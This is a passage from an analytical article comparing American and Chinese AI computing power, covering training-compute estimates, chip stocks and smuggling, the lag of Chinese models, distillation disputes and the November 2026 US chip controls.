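| Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 (Nvidia = 100) | 100 | under 4 | over 25 |

**Training compute** is easy to estimate when a developer describes its model. The usual rule is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

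*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that are active for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

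The hardware figures are consistent with the first estimate. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cites DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in AI, so the chips could have done at most about 10²⁵ operations in that time. To match the first estimate, they would have had to run at about a third of their maximum speed, which is realistic for a large training run.

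The leading American companies publish neither *N* nor *D* for their best models. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "Speculative", and its figure for Kimi K2 Thinking "Likely".

**A country's stock of chips** is harder to estimate because the chips differ greatly in speed. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips available to Chinese companies by source, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

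| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460 | 395–570 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904 | 560–1,100 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |
| Total | about 2,800 | 1,800–4,800 |

That is about 14 percent of the 20 million that ChinaTalk takes as the world total. In a companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its workloads, and also got 2.8 million. He warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

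A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

National shares of computing power can differ so much because some chips are rented across borders. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents a cluster of chips from the American company Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. Those chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, including Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but some of that power served Chinese customers.

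It also matters whether one counts chips or their computing power. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's customs data, puts China at 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites older Epoch figures of about 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, and a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Most estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power thus fall between five and ten.

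Yearly supply is the best guide to how the stock of computing power will change. Epoch AI estimates it from company earnings, disclosures and analysts' reports, and uses customs records to check where the chips go. Its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to 何, the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

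In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants to keep the export controls, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. He expected Huawei to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Epoch gives similar figures and thinks the ratio could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. These comparisons exaggerate the gap between the total American and Chinese supplies of computing power, because China also imports chips and has several smaller chip designers.

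Supply changes the stock quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old when the year ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 percent of the world's stock but receives only 5 percent of the new chips in a year when the stock grows 2.5-fold. Its share falls to 7 percent:

$$\frac{10 + 0.05 \times 150}{250} = 0.07$$

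### Estimating what smugglers hide

Customs records make chips easy to count, but they miss smuggled chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds for reasons like this, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips from its figures.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had gone missing or left legal channels by the end of 2025. Most of these chips come from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on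 China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, which gives 700,000.

Combining the two, Epoch gets 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute inside China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

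Other evidence suggests the true figure isn't tiny. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nanos, Patel and Sherman report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (*No Red Flags*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range, though the 1.5-gigawatt figure is newer and may include chips that arrived in 2026.

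### The Top500 without China's largest machines

Analysts once had a simpler way to compare computing power, the Top500 list. Since 1993 it has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. Owners usually run the test themselves and submit the results. The list clearly showed China's rise in the 2010s. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013, and Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors, replaced it in 2016. By November 2019 China had almost 230 of the 500 machines.

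Chinese operators then stopped submitting their largest new machines, probably in part to avoid provoking more American sanctions. By November 2024 China had only about 60 machines on the list. Taken at face value, that count would wrongly imply that Chinese supercomputing had collapsed.

In 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first on the Top500 list of supercomputers to exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second. A year earlier, Yong Liu and colleagues had won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation that they reported ran at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a new Chinese Sunway machine. They used less precise arithmetic than the Top500 test requires, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the machine was clearly similar in speed to Frontier. It never appeared on the list, so in this case a published paper was a better guide to China's computing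 power than the ranking.

The list is a poor guide to American AI as well. Companies gain little by taking an expensive cluster out of service to run the test, and many of the largest AI clusters, including xAI's Colossus, have never appeared on it. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, while developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and want different chips for that work.

### Sixteen times the compute, seven months ahead

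If more compute were the only reason models improved, a ratio of training compute would translate directly into a lag. When the leader's training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the leader now uses *r* times as much as the follower, the lag in months is:

$$12 \times \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

In 2024 Epoch found that the compute used to train the best models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The current rate is harder to determine because American companies disclose so little, but growth in the number of chips suggests it may now be lower. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table shows how far Kimi K2 Thinking should have been behind two American models at different rates of compute growth.

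| Yearly growth in training compute | Implied lag behind GPT-5 | Implied lag behind Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 21 months | 36 months |
| 4-fold | 24 months | 41 months |
| 3.3-fold | 28 months | 48 months |
| 2.5-fold | 36 months | 63 months |

On the ECI, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and Kimi K2 Thinking was also about seven months behind when it came out. Even the fastest growth rate in the table gives a lag three to five times as long as this.

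Errors in the American figures can't easily explain this. At fivefold annual growth, a seven-month lag implies a compute ratio of about 2.6. For that ratio to hold, GPT-5 would need to have used only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was more than two years older and much weaker.

Compute also poorly predicts how models rank within each country. These figures come from Epoch's data at the end of 2025, so some scores differ by about a point from Epoch's later scores.

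| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
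| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Qwen3-Max used more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and got the same score. The most extreme pair is DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, which came out within a month of each other with almost equal scores, although Grok 3 used nearly 90 times the compute. These results are consistent with Kaplan's law, which applies to models that developers train in the same way.

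### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap

The biggest reason is probably that algorithms improve. In a 2024 study for Epoch, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months, which makes each operation nearly three times as useful every year. American models therefore improve through better methods as well as more compute. If Chinese developers can use equally good methods, the lag in months becomes:

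$$12 \times \frac{\ln r}{\ln (g \times a)}$$

*a* is the yearly gain in efficiency. If *g* is five and *a* is three, Kimi K2 Thinking should have been about 12 months behind GPT-5 and 21 months behind Grok 4. This accounts for more than half of the discrepancy with GPT-5 and about half of that with Grok 4.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese developers work on efficiency out of necessity. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of the model's parameters for each token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but activates 32 billion, so training it took about a thirtieth of the operations needed for a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. DeepSeek has developed a way for models to process long texts with less computation, and other Chinese companies have adopted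 it. American companies use similar methods, so these can give China an advantage only if its developers use them better.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, hides some of the compute that went into a model. If a Chinese company distills an American model, the Chinese model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the American one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and says they stay close by doing this and by evading the chip controls. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have also made real advances of their own. Chan's view is probably more reliable, since Anthropic is a target of distillation and competes with these companies.

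Smuggled and rented chips help explain how Chinese companies could train such models despite the controls. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that, in one set of models developed entirely in China, developers had trained only two on Chinese chips. Smuggling and rental can't account for the ratio of 16, however, because Epoch's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking covers the whole training run, wherever the chips were.

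Training a single model in China has always been limited less by the country's total stock of chips than by how many good ones a company can gather in one place and spare from other work. ChinaTalk estimates the total stock at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. At a third of peak speed, 10,000 H100s, less than half a percent of that stock, could train Kimi K2 Thinking in about 15 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 100,000 H100s for almost six months, which is still under 4 percent of the stock.

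Final training runs are also a small part of what companies do with their chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and running models for customers. With the research half of the chips it had at the end of that year, OpenAI could have repeated GPT-5's training in less than three days. Most of the remaining research compute would have gone to experiments and other models. Allen points out that DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.6 million for V3 likewise covers only the final run, not the hundreds of experiments from which DeepSeek learned how to do it.

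### Running more copies and finding better methods

People who favour compute as a measure can reasonably reply that a country with a slightly worse model and many more chips can run far more copies of it, or let each copy work for longer. If two countries had equally good models and one had seven times the computing power, it could run about seven times as many copies at once to write software or look for security flaws. Compute may therefore be a better measure of a lead in production, or of the capacity for diffusion, than of a lead in performance.

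H100-equivalents are a poor unit for this purpose because they measure only arithmetic, while running a model also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. These count as only 224,000 H100s, but ChinaTalk thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would add almost 1.3 million to China's total.

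Anthropic also argues that a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. As AI models do more of the research, extra chips should speed it up further. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates was in all of China.

If this argument is right, the lag should grow. It didn't between 2023 and 2025, although American companies had far more chips throughout. Anthropic says smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation kept China close, and thinks closing those routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Another possible explanation is that published papers, released models and researchers who change jobs spread good methods too quickly for extra experiments to give anyone a lasting advantage. The record up to 2025 fits both explanations.

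### The controls of November 2026

A better test began on 19 November 2026, when a US Commerce Department licensing rule took effect. The rule aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that such chips provided more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk doubts that they were much use for large training runs, because of their distance from China. But the chips in a training run communicate mostly with one another, and Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

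The most specific account of the effects is a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Tencent has said its next model will be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

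Doubling the time between model releases would greatly increase China's lag if only one Chinese company mattered. If each new model starts five months behind American models, which improve steadily, the lag averages eight months with six months between releases and 11 months with 12. In practice, several Chinese companies take turns producing the country's best model, so the national lag should grow by less unless the controls slow all of them.

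Commentators expect the gap to widen. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI*, expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months, and Ahmed also suggested up to nine. These forecasts are cautious, since model tests are already consistent with a lag of six to nine months, and they could come true without any change in the actual lag.

Many of the people supplying the evidence have a stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI gain if the controls hold back their rivals, while Nvidia loses sales because of the controls and has argued against them. A Chinese company whose model is late may have an incentive to blame the US government for the delay. The Reuters account is more persuasive than most because it gives a planned date and a model size, but its sources are anonymous.

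China's own chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The longer term is less clear. Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, say the restrictions cut access to chips now but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Chan made a similar argument in April and expected the controls to slow Chinese AI but not stop it.

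Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months can be tested. If the United States enforces the rule firmly and Chinese models are still about seven months behind at the end of 2028, Anthropic's argument that compute determines the size of the lead will have failed. A lag of more than a year would support it. However, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects Washington to settle somewhere between strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing. In that case, a short lag could just mean that Chinese companies still had the chips.
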